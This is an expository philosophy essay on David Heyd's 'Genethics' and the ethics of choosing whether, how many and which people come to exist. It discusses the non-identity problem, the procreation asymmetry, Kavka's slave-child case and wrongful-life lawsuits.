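# David Heyd on genesis problems: the ethics of choosing who comes to exist

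## What a genesis problem is

A genesis problem is a choice that determines whether people will exist, how many will exist, or who they will be. A couple deciding whether to have another child faces one. Suppose instead that the couple expects to have more children and is considering leaving a house built with asbestos, because the dust could make those children ill. This is also a moral question about people who do not exist yet, but it is not a genesis problem, because the children will exist whether or not the couple moves, and the move affects only their health.

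In *Genethics* (1992), the Israeli philosopher David Heyd used these two cases to separate creating people from looking after people who will exist anyway. The distinction does not depend on whether people are alive yet. If a company's baby food poisons a child, the company has harmed that child, even if the parents had not yet conceived the child when the company tinned the food. The child would have existed anyway, so we can compare the sick life with a healthy one. When the choice is whether to have the child at all, we cannot make that comparison. Heyd calls people "potential" if their existence depends on the choice at hand, and calls everyone else, alive now or later, "actual".

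Heyd argues that philosophers came to the subject late because, for most of history, people had little say over how many children they had or when, and less over what the children would be like. Future generations therefore seemed a given part of the world. Contraception, genetic screening and government population policy made them a matter of choice, and nuclear weapons gave one generation the power to prevent any more from following.

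### Where the name comes from

Heyd credits the term "genesis problem" to the economist Partha Dasgupta, citing a 1987 essay on population policy and the 1988 article *Lives and well-being*. Dasgupta asked how many people to create, and in the pure form of the problem nobody exists yet. In the 1988 article, he also claims that non-existence is not a state, so choosing between populations of different sizes differs in kind from choosing how a fixed population should live. Dasgupta kept using the term. In *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, the economist Eric Maskin describes the later version as an exercise in which an outside observer picks the population size that maximizes total well-being, and he suggests picturing God the Father as the observer.

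Heyd widened Dasgupta's term "genesis problem" from questions about the number of people to include questions about their existence and identity. He drew on the biblical story behind the name, in which God must decide whether to make human beings, and what sort of creature they will be, before he can decide how many to make. In Heyd's reading of Genesis 1, God settles all three questions for the same reason. He wants his image in the world, so he creates people, makes them resemble him, and tells them to multiply. Heyd warns that he is not doing theology. He uses the story as a thought experiment with a creator, some possible creatures, and no other people to complicate the matter.

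Heyd proposed the word "genethics" for the study of such choices and kept "ethics" for the treatment of people who exist independently of them. David Suzuki and Peter Knudtson had already published a book called *GenEthics* in 1988, and the Polish philosopher Barbara Chyrowicz (2006) compares the two uses of the word in *Problem argumentacji z odpowiedzialności za przyszłe pokolenia*. Suzuki and Knudtson wrote about the morality of applied genetics, including biological weapons, human hybrids and the use of genetic information. Heyd, who said his manuscript was nearly finished when their book appeared, had a wider subject, which he summed up in the words genesis, generation and genetics. The narrower sense has become more common. Chyrowicz notes that *A Companion to Genethics* (2002) also uses the word to mean roughly the ethics of gene technology.

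### Pure and impure cases

A genesis problem is pure when it involves only the creator and the people who might be created, and impure when the choice also affects other people who are alive or sure to live. God's decision to create humans on the sixth day is the model of a pure problem. Human decisions are rarely close to pure, since a new child changes the lives of its brothers and sisters, and a country's birth rate affects how well everyone there can live.

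Heyd uses the word "pure" somewhat loosely. In his introduction he writes that no human choice can be absolutely pure, because the people who make it have interests of their own. Yet in his first chapter he treats a real lawsuit over a child's having been born as a pure case, because there was no child, or even a fetus, when the doctor gave the parents bad advice. Purity is probably best understood as a matter of degree. Heyd claims that the purer the problem, the fewer standards there are for solving it. Future people's needs and rights can guide a decision when their number and nature are mostly fixed, but they offer less guidance as more of this comes under the chooser's control.

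Each of the three dimensions has its own way of causing trouble.

- **Existence.** Most people see a moral difference between killing a fetus and using contraception, whatever they think of abortion. One explanation is that contraception deprives nobody of anything. But if human life is a good thing, it is fair to ask why its absence should not count as bad, and whether never having lived is as bad as being dead.
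- **Number.** Heyd takes an example from the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Rich countries send food to starving people in India and save some number of lives, x. The survivors have children in an overcrowded country, and in the next generation x + n people starve. Whatever one makes of the demographic forecast, the puzzle is not the familiar one of sacrificing some people to save others. Many of the later victims would exist only because of the aid, and it is unclear whether their deaths belong in the sum on the same terms.
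- **Identity.** Parents who can choose the sex of their future child may imagine that they are picking the best traits for "it", as if a child without any traits were waiting to receive them. Heyd thinks there is no such child. The parents are choosing between one possible person and another, and neither is there to have a preference.

In practice the dimensions overlap. Whoever decides to create people has to create some number of them, of some kind.

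### Better for someone, or simply better

At the end of the sixth day, God looks at the world and finds it "very good". Heyd asks what kind of good this could be. One reading is that a world with people is better than a world without them. This is the impersonal view of value, on which a state of the world can be better or worse without being so for anyone. The other reading is that creation was good for God, who wanted his image spread. That fits the person-affecting view, on which something is good or bad only if it is good or bad for someone.

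In everyday ethics, the person-affecting and impersonal views usually agree. Curing a sick woman is good for her, and an impersonalist will add that it improves the world. The views disagree when an option adds or removes people. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart preferred a universe of two million happy beings to a universe of one million equally happy ones, but admitted he would not know how to argue with someone who felt differently. From a person-affecting standpoint, it is hard to see whom the larger universe is better for. The first million gain nothing from the addition, and the second million would not have existed to miss anything if they had been left out.

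Heyd places most of the Western tradition on the impersonal side, citing Aristotle, Bentham and Marx, and places Spinoza and Nietzsche on the other. He admits that this classification is partly a matter of interpretation, since these philosophers rarely faced a case that forced them to choose between the two views. Bentham's place is uncertain, for example, because the article that opened the modern debate puts him on the other side.

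Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) answers a stock objection to utilitarianism, the theory that morality is about promoting happiness. Critics said that if the theory were true, we would have to produce as many children as possible, so long as each had more happiness than misery. Narveson replied that Bentham and Mill wanted everyone to be as happy as possible, which means only that anyone who exists should be as happy as possible and implies nothing about whether to add people.

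Narveson made the point with an imaginary country called Fervia. Its king announces that the Fervians' general happiness will soon rise because a city of extremely happy Martians is joining the realm. The average does rise, but no Fervian is any happier. A birth can raise the average in the same way. Suppose N people have total happiness H and an average, H/N, of 1. If a child with happiness 2 is born, the new average, (H + 2)/(N + 1), is above 1. The average has risen because it now includes the child, but the child is not happier than before, because it did not exist before. So the child's own happiness gives no moral reason to have it. Parents or neighbours may gain from the birth, and Narveson counts such indirect effects. He even allows a duty to have children in the rare event that a population would suffer from being too small.

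Narveson thought misery was different, and that a couple who know their child would be miserable have a duty not to have it. This looks inconsistent, and he concedes that if being born cannot make someone happy, it cannot make someone miserable either. His answer relies on the logical form of a duty to relieve suffering, "for every person x, if x is suffering, relieve x", or ∀x(Fx → Gx), which is equivalent to ∀x(¬Fx ∨ Gx). A childless couple cannot break such a rule, or a rule about making everyone happy, with respect to a child they never had. But if they have a miserable child whose suffering they could have prevented, they have broken the rule about suffering.

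Philosophers now call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. Narveson's argument makes the two judgements consistent but doesn't show that they are true. It depends on stating duties as conditionals about whoever exists, and someone who shares Smart's preference has no reason to accept that wording. Narveson saw that the wording also has awkward implications. A duty to make everyone *as happy as possible* would rule out nearly every birth, since hardly any child will be that happy, and he doubted that there was such a duty. Decades later, after giving up utilitarianism, he still held the central idea that nobody confers life on a child by bringing it into existence, because beforehand there is no one to confer it on.

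### A different child

Derek Parfit posed the hardest test for the person-affecting view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which set the terms for most later work. In one of his cases, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a baby. She is too young to give a child a good start, and most people think she ought to wait. The obvious reason is that she is treating her child badly.

Parfit denies that she is. If she waits several years, she will conceive a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Waiting would do nothing for the child she would have had at fourteen, who would never have lived. If that child's life is worth living despite its bad start, the girl's decision was not worse for the child than the alternative. If nobody else suffers by it, the decision was bad for no one. The non-identity problem is that it still seems wrong.

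The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets it out as a clash of three beliefs:

1. An act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody who exists or will exist.
2. Giving someone a flawed life worth having, when that person could have had no other, does not make things worse for them.
3. Some acts of exactly this kind are wrong.

At least one of the three has to go. Most often philosophers have given up the first, which is the person-affecting view itself.

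Even a short delay can change which child is born. Heyd remarks that a child conceived now and a child conceived in two months' time are different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a delay of moments is enough, because hundreds of millions of sperm are in competition. Freezing eggs would hardly help the fourteen-year-old have the same child later, because fertilising an egg in the laboratory would very probably produce a different child. The problem also extends beyond families. Parfit asked how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

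This complicates the asbestos house example. Heyd's contrast requires the couple to have the same children whether they move or stay, but moving could easily change the night on which they conceive, and therefore which children they have. The definition still holds, since the only test is whether a person's existence depends on the choice, but many choices that look like ordinary care for the future may be genesis problems.

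### Heyd's answer

Heyd keeps the person-affecting view and accepts its implication that people who face a genesis problem should be guided only by the interests, ideals, rights and duties of the creators and, in impure cases, of all other actual people. He holds that the potential child has no claim on them to be born or to be spared birth.

He calls this generocentrism, and grants that it is a radical position with few advocates. In his preface he writes that there is "no knockdown argument" for it, and that its opponents have none either. He therefore argues by comparison, trying to show that accepting impersonal value, or giving potential people moral standing, leads to conclusions even harder to accept than his own. He also tries to show that ordinary human motives soften the harsher consequences of his view. Parents generally want healthy children, for their own sake as well as the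 children's, and no generation wants to grow old in an overcrowded world. So he expects most common convictions about having children to survive his theory, though for different reasons than people usually give.

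## Heyd's argument that only actual people count

Heyd's claim that a potential child has no moral standing depends on where he draws the line between potential and actual people. His test is whether someone's existence depends on a human choice, regardless of when they are born. In his example, Americans making long-term economic and environmental policy around 1990 take it for granted that 120 million Mexicans will be alive in the twenty-first century. The planners cannot name any of these people but have no say in whether they will exist, so for the planners they are actual and deserve consideration. By contrast, a child is potential for a couple wondering whether to conceive it, even though it would be born much sooner and they could guess far more about it.

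Heyd allows that an actual person's claim can be weak, since we may owe less to future people if we know little about their needs or are unsure that they will exist. Floris (2026) defends a graded view of this sort, on which distant future people already have rights, but less stringent ones than living people have. To the interests of potential people, however, Heyd gives no weight, and he contrasts this "noncount" with economists' practice of discounting the future.

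Parfit and the philosopher Gregory Kavka saw a difficulty. A national energy policy affects when people conceive, so in time nearly everyone alive will owe their existence to it. By Heyd's definition, nearly all future people then seem potential, and the planners could ignore them. Heyd answers by separating existence from identity. The policy settles which individuals will be born, but people will exist whatever the policy, and they will need clean air, food and water. As people with those needs they are actual, so the planners owe them breathable air. The philosopher R. I. Sikora uses the term "inevitable slot" for a place in the future that someone is bound to fill.

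This answer fits badly with the rest of the theory. The people who breathe the dirty air would not have existed under another policy, so they could not have breathed clean air instead. To call the dirty policy worse, Heyd has to compare how well different people would do in the same position. But elsewhere he rejects comparisons between two potential people who share only a description, because he thinks such comparisons lead directly to impersonal value.

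### Actual for one person, potential for another

Heyd imagines two couples on a desert island, each thinking of having a child. Neither couple has the power or the right to interfere with the other's decision. Each couple's future child is therefore potential for its own parents and actual for the neighbours. The neighbours must consider its interests, even when deciding whether to have a child themselves, but its parents need not consider them when deciding whether to have it.

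The same person can count as actual or potential depending on what the chooser knows, can do and is entitled to do. Someone who learns how to control conception turns an actual child into a potential one. Heyd says the Chinese state of his day treated future children as potential because it ranked the interests of society above parents' right to decide. A state that left the decision to parents would have to treat the same children as actual.

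Heyd thinks this seems strange only because we picture future people waiting in limbo to be let in. Being potential is a relation between one person's existence and another person's choice, not a faint way of existing. Other moral relations vary in the same way. For example, responsibility depends on knowledge, and duty depends on power.

That answers the charge of contradiction, but the analogy with duty is weak. Ordinarily, power and knowledge add to what we owe people. A passer-by who can swim, for example, has a duty to a drowning child that a non-swimmer lacks. On Heyd's view, gaining power over whether a child will exist removes a duty to consider the child. Suppose a company wants to bury toxic waste beside a town whose children will be born whatever it does. The company must consider them. Suppose instead that a government plans to found a town and bury the waste there, and the town's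 children will exist only if the plan goes ahead. The government has more power over these children than the company has over the others, because it decides whether they will exist. But on Heyd's view that makes them potential people for the government, so their future illnesses give it no reason, for their sake, to reject the plan.

The problem is limited because the children lack standing only in the decision to create them. Once they are born, the government owes them what it owes anyone. Still, a person's moral status in such a decision depends on who has the power to make it, and Heyd's distinction does not determine who should have that power. He admits that whether society may stop parents from passing on a genetic disease depends on a prior moral view about the parents' privacy.

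### Presentism, actualism and necessitarianism

Philosophers now sort person-affecting views by whose welfare they leave out. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley distinguishes three such views. Presentism leaves out future people, actualism leaves out people who never live, and necessitarianism leaves out people whose existence depends on our choice. The table applies these views to a couple deciding whether to have a child.

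| Whose interests? | Presentism | Actualism | Necessitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living neighbour | Count | Count | Count |
| A child the neighbours will have in any case | Do not count | Count | Count |
| The couple's child, if they go on to have it | Do not count | Count | Do not count |
| The couple's child, if they decide against it | Do not count | Do not count | Do not count |

Although Heyd uses the word "actual", his view is closest to necessitarianism. Thornley finds him necessitarian in some places and actualist in others, but Heyd's definition of a potential person favours the necessitarian reading. He differs from necessitarians in one case, where I could prevent a birth but have no right to. Heyd treats the child as actual for me, whereas a necessitarian asks only whether its existence depends on my choice.

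Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, attributes actualism to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who wanted to respect the interests of future people without admitting merely possible ones. The view has the odd result that whether an act is wrong can depend on whether someone performs it. Suppose a couple know that their child would be wretched. If they have the child, its misery counts and they have acted wrongly. If they do not, the child never lives, and its misery was never a reason against having it. Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, counts such shifts among his reasons for rejecting actualism.

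Heyd avoids the shift, because for the couple the child is potential whatever they do. But this also means that the child's misery never counts in their decision. Thornley describes a woman, Nikita, who imposes a small burden on people who exist anyway to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If those lives don't count and nothing else is at stake, she acts wrongly, yet her act seems right.

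Gustafsson also has a two-stage case against actualism, and its numbers work against necessitarianism too. We can picture Alice as a woman and Bob as a child she might have. Without a child, Alice has a well-being of 3. If she has Bob and looks after him, she has 2 and he has 5. If she has him and neglects him, she has 4 and he has 1. Once Bob exists he counts, so utilitarianism requires her to look after him, for a total of 7 rather than 5. Before he exists only Alice counts, and since she knows she would end up with 2 if she had him, she ought to stay childless. Following the theory at each stage therefore leaves Alice, the only person who counted at the start, with 3, when she could have had 4 by having Bob and neglecting him.

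Gustafsson thinks that no theory with this result can be right. The result is less of a problem for Heyd, who holds that children have full claims on their parents once they are born, so a woman who stays childless because she foresees those claims is behaving sensibly.

### The three premises

Heyd develops the argument for his view over two chapters, and it rests on three premises.

1. Value is always value for beings with volitions, that is, with wants, interests, ideals and the like.
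2. Being created cannot make the created person better or worse off, because non-existence is not a state that anyone is in.
3. A moral reason to create or not to create someone must rest on making somebody better or worse off.

If all three are true, the potential child's own welfare is irrelevant to the decision, and only actual people can supply reasons for or against creating it.

Heyd calls the theory of value in premise 1 volitionism. It holds that a thing can be good only if it is good for some being who can want things. A clean river matters because of what it does for such beings, not for the river itself. A thing can be good for someone who doesn't think it is. For example, saving the rain forest can be good for Brazilians who deny that it is.

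Heyd concludes that "existence is not a moral predicate". On his view, the existence of anything has value only through its effect on beings with volitions, and this includes the existence of those beings themselves. People who are alive can value their own lives, and most do. Before there were any people, their arrival could not have been good for anyone, unless God wanted them. Heyd compares human beings to the metre rod in Paris, which served as the standard of length and so could not itself be measured.

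Robert Nozick, writing in 1981, also thought that value involves a relation to beings who seek it. But he gave these beings a cosmic role in bringing value into the world, and held that "it is valuable that there be values". Heyd asks for whom it is valuable. People who already value things may be glad that valuing goes on, but nobody can prefer it to the alternative without already valuing something. He compares valuing to a game, whose rules apply only once there are players. He is right that a condition for value need not itself have value, but this shows only that Nozick's conclusion doesn't follow from the need for valuers. Someone who believes in impersonal value can still think it is good that valuers exist, so Heyd's case against Nozick depends on premise 1.

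### Value that is good for no one

The classic challenge to premise 1 comes from G. E. Moore, who imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see, one very beautiful and the other ugly, and thought the beautiful one was better. Henry Sidgwick held that nothing is good apart from its relation to human existence, and Heyd agrees with him. Heyd thinks people are drawn to Moore's answer because they confuse impersonal value with objective value. Headaches may be objectively bad, but they are bad because of what they do to the people who have them. Moore's example is also weak evidence because readers have to picture the beautiful world to judge it, and so become its spectators.

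Parfit's challenge is harder to dismiss because it concerns people. In *Reasons and Persons* he proposed that, if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the others would have had. In *The Value of Existence*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) give an example in which we can bring about either a future where everyone has an excellent life or one with the same number of different people, all of whose lives are hellish. The present generation does equally well either way. If existence cannot be better or worse for a person than non-existence, neither future is better for anyone, and on Heyd's premises neither is better at all. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find it hard to believe that anyone would seriously accept this.

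Heyd could question whether present people are unaffected. Most of us have ideals for our descendants, and he counts ideals among volitions, so we have a reason of our own to prefer the excellent lives. But on this account the hellish future is bad only because we would mind it, and a generation that did not mind would have no reason to prevent it. *Couldn't Be Happier (2025)* raises a worry about the milder intuition that we have moral reason to create someone with a great life instead of someone else with a good one. Giving up that intuition would help Heyd with ordinary cases, but it would do little to make hellish lives acceptable.

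Parfit later changed the basis of his challenge. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), he called his earlier appeal to impersonal principles "a bad mistake" and argued instead that creating people can be good or bad for them. This moves the dispute to Heyd's other two premises.

### Comparing a life with no life

Heyd defends premise 2 with the example of the biblical Job, who curses the day he was born. Job can imagine a world without himself, but he cannot imagine being better off in it, because he would not be there. Heyd takes Job's wish never to have been born as an expression of extreme pain, not a coherent comparison. He thinks death is different because it cuts short a person's plans and desires, so there is someone for whom it is bad. This is why, on his view, we owe gratitude to someone who saves our life but not to our parents for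 conceiving us.

The philosopher John Broome gave the best-known argument for the same conclusion. If it is better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then it would have been worse for her if she had never lived. But if she had never lived, nothing could have been worse for her, because she would not have existed.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that the inference is invalid. "Better for" is a relation between a person and two states of affairs. The states are abstract and can be compared whether or not they come about, but the person has to exist. The woman does exist, so it can be true that her life is better for her than non-existence, and that non-existence is worse for her. It does not follow that non-existence *would have been* worse for her if she had not existed, because the relation requires a person and she would have been missing.

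To explain what the comparison means without giving the unborn a level of well-being, they imagine a guardian angel who cares about only one person. For that person's sake, the angel would prefer no life to a life of torment, and a good life to none. They admit that this may be circular if acting for someone's sake already means seeking what is better for them. Even so, the test gives clear answers in extreme cases, which Heyd's view does not allow.

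In *Comparing existence and non-existence*, Greaves and Cusbert (2021) object that the metaphysical case against such comparisons would imply that no world is better than any other for anyone. They suggest treating "better for" as a relation between two possible lives, meaning ways things might go for a given person, so that the person need not be one of the things related. This leaves open whether existence can be better than non-existence. *Glad to be alive* (2023) goes further and argues that an existing person's life can be better for them than never having existed.

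These replies weaken premise 2, though Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's version helps some possible people more than others. If a couple decides against having a happy child, the decision still isn't worse for anyone. But if they have a wretched child, someone exists for whom non-existence would be better, and the couple could have known this in advance.

### Bad without being worse

Heyd's critics may not need to refute premise 2. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, agrees with Heyd that being created cannot be better or worse for anyone, but argues that it can be *good* or *bad* for the person created. A life is good for the person living it if the good in it outweighs the bad, which involves no comparison with non-existence. McMahan calls these effects of being created existential benefits and harms.

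He cites earlier work by Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman on this kind of non-comparative harm, which means putting someone in a bad state, whatever state they would otherwise have been in. A life-saving amputation may look like an example, since losing a limb seems bad for the patient even though the alternative was death. McMahan points out that a comparison could still explain the harm, because the patient is worse off than if they had never fallen ill. No such comparison is possible for a whole life, and he concludes that a full account of harm needs both comparative and non-comparative harms.

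Parfit adopts the idea and applies it to Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. He argues that Sam's existence would be the worse outcome, since Sam would have a terrible life, whereas never existing would not be bad for him. If Sam were already alive and we filled his life with suffering, we would clearly be harming him. Parfit sees no reason why the suffering should be less bad for Sam because the same act brought him into existence. If he is right, premise 3 is too narrow, because we can have a reason not to create Sam even though creating him makes nobody worse off.

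Heyd wrote before Parfit and McMahan made these arguments, but his book suggests two replies. He first asks whether the act of creating a happy person should be credited with all the happiness in that person's life or only with starting it. McMahan acknowledges that philosophers disagree about this, but the difficulty is mainly one of measurement, and we can see that Sam's life is bad for him without an exact figure. Heyd's better reply is that if we harm Sam by creating him, we also benefit a happy child by creating it, and so have a moral reason to have happy children. Heyd thinks this conclusion is as hard to accept as anything in his own view, but Parfit and McMahan accept it.

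Heyd also makes a concession that weakens his position. He considers someone whose life is not worth living but who cannot bring themselves to end it, because suicide would be painful or against their religion. This person did not choose to enter life and cannot leave it, and Heyd grants that creating them might be a wrong. He calls this "a serious qualification" of his view, and decides that it is wiser to accept it and limit his discussion to lives worth living. But if parents can wrong a child by bringing it into a life it cannot escape, they have a reason, for that child's sake, not to conceive it, which means that a potential person's prospects do count, at least when they are bad enough.

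### Choosing between packages

Heyd does not expect any one argument to settle the matter. His method is a version of reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's procedure of adjusting principles and considered judgements to each other until they fit. Heyd thinks the usual procedure fails here because few people have firm judgements about creating people, and because the people we create may not share our judgements and we may even be deciding what they will be like. He therefore treats more as open to revision, including theories of what value is and how far morality extends. He borrows Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea.

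Heyd holds that a set of views must first be consistent. He then asks which implausible beliefs we would have to accept with it, which principles we would have to abandon, and which questions would no longer belong to morality. He admits that there is no fixed way to add up these drawbacks and that reasonable people may weigh them differently. An impersonal theory implies a duty to add happy people to the world, while his own implies that a child's misery is no reason against creating it. He finds these implications "more or less equally counterintuitive", so he doesn't think intuition alone favors either theory. He hopes his view will prove better overall, partly because he thinks that facts about human motives make its harsh implications matter little in practice.

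That comparison assumes there are only two packages. In 1992 Heyd could not see how there could be a middle ground between impersonal and person-affecting value, but Parfit later tried to find one. According to his Wide Principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have, even if the people who benefit are different. Heyd could object that this principle is really impersonal, because nobody gains when a happier person is born in place of a less happy one. But each benefit it counts is good for the person who receives it, which is all that premise 1 requires. Someone can therefore accept volitionism and still reject generocentrism, an option that Heyd's comparison leaves out.

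## The non-identity problem and children born to hard lives

Heyd and Parfit agree that Parfit's fourteen-year-old girl does not make her child worse off by having it now. They also agree that she ought to wait, but disagree about why.

People trying to persuade the girl to wait will naturally tell her that waiting would be better for "her child". Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, compares this to saying that a general always makes his side the winning side. A general can do that by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, but only winning battles takes military skill. If the girl waits, "her child" will have a better start, but only because those words will then refer to a different child.

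Parfit concludes that the objection to the girl's decision has to be the impersonal one that a later child would have had a better life. It follows that it would have been better if her actual child had never lived and she had had a later child instead. Parfit thinks he could accept this even if he were the actual child, because it does not imply that his life is bad or that his mother should regret having him.

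Heyd rejects the impersonal objection and looks for reasons that concern people who exist anyway. He considers a woman with rubella. If she conceives now, her child will be deaf, but if she waits three months to recover, she will have a different child who can hear. Both children are potential for her, since her choice determines which one will exist, so the deaf child has no right not to be born and the hearing child has no right to be born. But a deaf child may place an extra burden on the parents, existing siblings and society. Heyd thinks such burdens can create a moral duty to wait, and he calls a woman who refuses "in some sense masochistic". He criticises the fourteen-year-old as immature and irrational. He adds that if she knows she cannot fulfil a mother's duties, she wrongs her own moral integrity by becoming a mother, though she does not wrong the child.

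These reasons cover most real cases, but they depend on circumstances. If the woman with rubella were rich, had no other children, and would be just as happy raising a deaf child, Heyd would have little to say against her conceiving now. If waiting would also mean losing a job she wanted, his theory could even favour conceiving now, while Parfit's objection would remain the same.

### People who will exist, whoever they are

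The same difficulty arises for whole societies. In Parfit's Depletion case, a community uses up its resources. Life is slightly better for two centuries than it would have been under conservation, then much worse for many centuries. By then everyone alive will owe their existence to the policy, so if their lives are worth living, the policy is worse for nobody. In *Persons in Prospect*, J. David Velleman pictures such people walking to work and reading by candlelight because we wasted resources, and having to admit that we could not have saved those resources for them.

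Heyd answers that future people are actual as human beings even though their identities are not fixed, but this does not identify anyone whom Depletion makes worse off. He could say instead that every human being needs breathable air, and that we wrong whoever lives later if we leave them none. This would not require comparing different people. But on the same grounds, a child with a painful genetic disease could complain that its parents had brought it into a life without something every human being needs, and Heyd does not allow that complaint.

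It is unclear why Heyd's answer doesn't also cover a couple who are certain to have one child and are only deciding when. Whoever their child turns out to be will need hearing as much as future citizens need clean air. Heyd says the rubella case is different because the choice is between two particular individuals, but an energy policy also determines which individuals will live. A better explanation is that the couple could still decide to have no child, whereas energy planners cannot stop people from having children. That fits his definition of a potential person, but it has an odd result if a health ministry urges women with rubella to wait, knowing that nearly all of them will have a child anyway. The ministry can give this advice for the children's sake because the children are actual for it, but the women cannot follow the advice for the children's sake because for them the children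 are only potential.

Heyd later weakened his own answer. In *The Intractability of the Nonidentity Problem* (2009), the first chapter of Melinda Roberts and David Wasserman's collection *Harming Future Persons*, he discusses Caspar Hare's suggestion that parents can harm "my future child", whoever turns out to fit that description. Heyd replies that only particular people, not types of person, have interests. He also argues that a social contract of the kind John Rawls described gives rights only to people whose identity is fixed "in the strong numerical sense". Most of the people whom an energy policy affects in the distant future would fail that test, so Heyd could not apply it to them and still say that the planners owe them clean air.

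### The slave child

The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case that makes the person-affecting view look worse. In a society where slavery is legal, a slaveholder offers a couple who had decided to remain childless $50,000 to have a child and hand it over as a slave. The couple and the slaveholder both gain, and the child would not otherwise have existed. If the child's life is worth living, the deal therefore seems to make nobody worse off, yet Kavka finds it morally outrageous.

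Heyd replies that the couple wrong the child when they hand it over. By then it is an actual person with a right not to be sold, and it could have lived free. In his later chapter, Heyd endorses a similar argument by Roberts, who points out that the couple could have no child, have a child and sell it, or have the same child and let it live free. The fourteen-year-old, by contrast, cannot give the child she conceives now the better start that a later child would have.

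Kavka had anticipated this reply, and suggested we suppose that the couple know before conceiving that they will have no choice about giving up the child. Heyd answers that the case would then resemble one of inherited disease, and that our outrage should lessen. He adds that being a slave would still not be part of the child's identity, because the child could easily imagine having been born and not sold.

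That last point is hard to reconcile with what Heyd says about the Risky Policy, another of Parfit's cases. *Genetic Modification and Future Generations* (Sackris 2006) describes a society that chooses nuclear over solar power to live slightly better now. Five hundred years later, radiation causes people to die painlessly at forty, but none of them would have existed under the solar policy. Matthew Hanser argued that the policy harms these people, who would have gone on living happily if the radiation had not leaked. Heyd calls this a fallacy because the leak is "tied up" with their existence. But once the couple can't avoid the sale, it is tied up with the slave child's existence in the same way, and the radiation victims can just as easily imagine having been born and spared. If Heyd separates the harm from the act of creation in one case, he needs a reason not to do so in the other.

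Heyd also replies that the couple's willingness to make the deal reflects badly on their character, and that they support an institution that corrupts everyone who lives with it. He even suggests that they would wrong the slaveholder if they knew that a court would strike down the contract. He does not think that using a child as a means is objectionable in itself, because he thinks all parents do this, whether they want support in old age, an heir to the family business or emotional satisfaction.

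If creating the child does not wrong it, it remains unclear what is wrong with the couple's character. Heyd himself asks of parents who deliberately create a disabled child, "If it is sadism, what is wrong with sadism?" He answers that sadistic parents damage themselves and may damage other people who exist. In the 2009 chapter he adds that people indifferent to a planned child's welfare are likely to neglect it after birth. Both points are plausible, but they treat callousness mainly as a warning sign of harm to people who exist. Most people would say the couple are callous because the child's future suffering should have stopped them, but Heyd cannot agree.

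### Happy children and miserable ones

Heyd rejects the procreation asymmetry. If potential people have no moral standing, their prospects are irrelevant, good or bad, so we have no duty for the child's sake either to create a happy child or to avoid creating a miserable one. He also thinks it makes no sense to resent our parents for an unhappy birth. Kavka proposed a duty not to create "restricted" lives, which seriously lack something that generally makes life worth living. Heyd rejects this too, because it still lets the quality of a potential life count.

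This puts Heyd at odds with Narveson, whose defence of the asymmetry relied on a duty to relieve suffering, which a childless couple cannot break. Heyd finds the defence inconsistent. Narveson admits that giving birth to a child does not inflict pain on it, yet he says that parents inflict pain if they know the child will go hungry or fall ill. Narveson also counts the absence of a sufferer as fulfilling the duty. Heyd thinks only someone who believes in impersonal value can do this, since nobody gains from the absence.

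The last criticism seems unfair, because Narveson need not say that anyone gains, only that nobody can break a rule about sufferers where there are none. He has more trouble with misery that parents cannot relieve. Parents who let their child go hungry break the rule after its birth, and Heyd can agree that they wrong the child. But parents who do all they can for a child with an incurable disease break no rule after its birth, so Narveson must say that they broke the rule by conceiving the child. Heyd denies this in his later chapter, saying that we cannot regard a person's pain as caused by the parents' act of creating them. But if the parents knew of the disease, they foresaw the pain and could have prevented it, which is usually enough for us to hold someone responsible.

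Narveson later gave a second argument, that a miserable child is less happy than another child the couple could have had. He compared this to setting up a business when a different one would have been more successful. Heyd answers that we judge a business by its benefits to us, while the dispute about new people is over whether their own happiness counts. Heyd is right that Narveson can't compare two potential children without moving towards Parfit's impersonal view. Narveson's argument would also count against having a happy child whenever a happier one was possible.

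Heyd makes an exception for people who find life unbearable but cannot end it, and this exception breaks the symmetry more often than he suggests. A baby cannot end its life, so the exception seems to apply when a disease will give a child a few years of severe pain and then kill it. The symmetry is hardest to believe in cases like this. The 2009 chapter restates the symmetry without the exception.

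### Suing for having been born

Courts have had to decide whether a child can sue over its own conception. Heyd's main example is *Zeitsov v. Katz*, which the Supreme Court of Israel decided in 1986. A woman from a family with a serious genetic disease asked a doctor whether her children might inherit it, intending not to conceive if there was a danger. The doctor, allegedly through negligence, told her there was no cause for concern. She had a boy with the disease, which meant a short life of very low quality. The parents sued for themselves and in his name. All the judges allowed the parents' claim, and four of the five allowed the boy's, but those four disagreed about how the doctor had damaged him.

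Judge Aharon Barak compared the boy's life with a healthy life. The Supreme Court of Israel later summarised his reasoning in *Hammer v. Amit* (2012), saying that the law protects an interest in living without a defect, not an interest in never living. A child could therefore claim for a fairly mild disability. Judge Miriam Ben-Porat objected that the boy could never have been healthy, so Barak was measuring the damage against "an imaginary reality". She compared the boy's life with not being born, and would have allowed a claim only in the rare cases where society agreed that not being born would have been better. Even then, she wanted the damages to help the child function as well as the disability allowed. Barak replied that judges cannot assess the absence of life.

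Heyd thinks that each judge refuted the other and that together they left the boy's claim without a basis. The boy could not have existed without the illness, so he cannot complain that he was not born healthy. He might never have existed, but he cannot say that this would have been better for him. His parents, however, can compare raising a sick child with raising a healthy one, adopting, or having no child.

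Heyd still thinks the doctor should pay. Once the boy is born he is an actual person, and society must look after him. Heyd therefore proposes that society sue the negligent party for the harm to society's own interests and spend the damages on the child. If the parents were negligent, he suggests that society could withhold free services and make them bear the costs. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with his concern for actual people, since the child could suffer if the parents could not pay.

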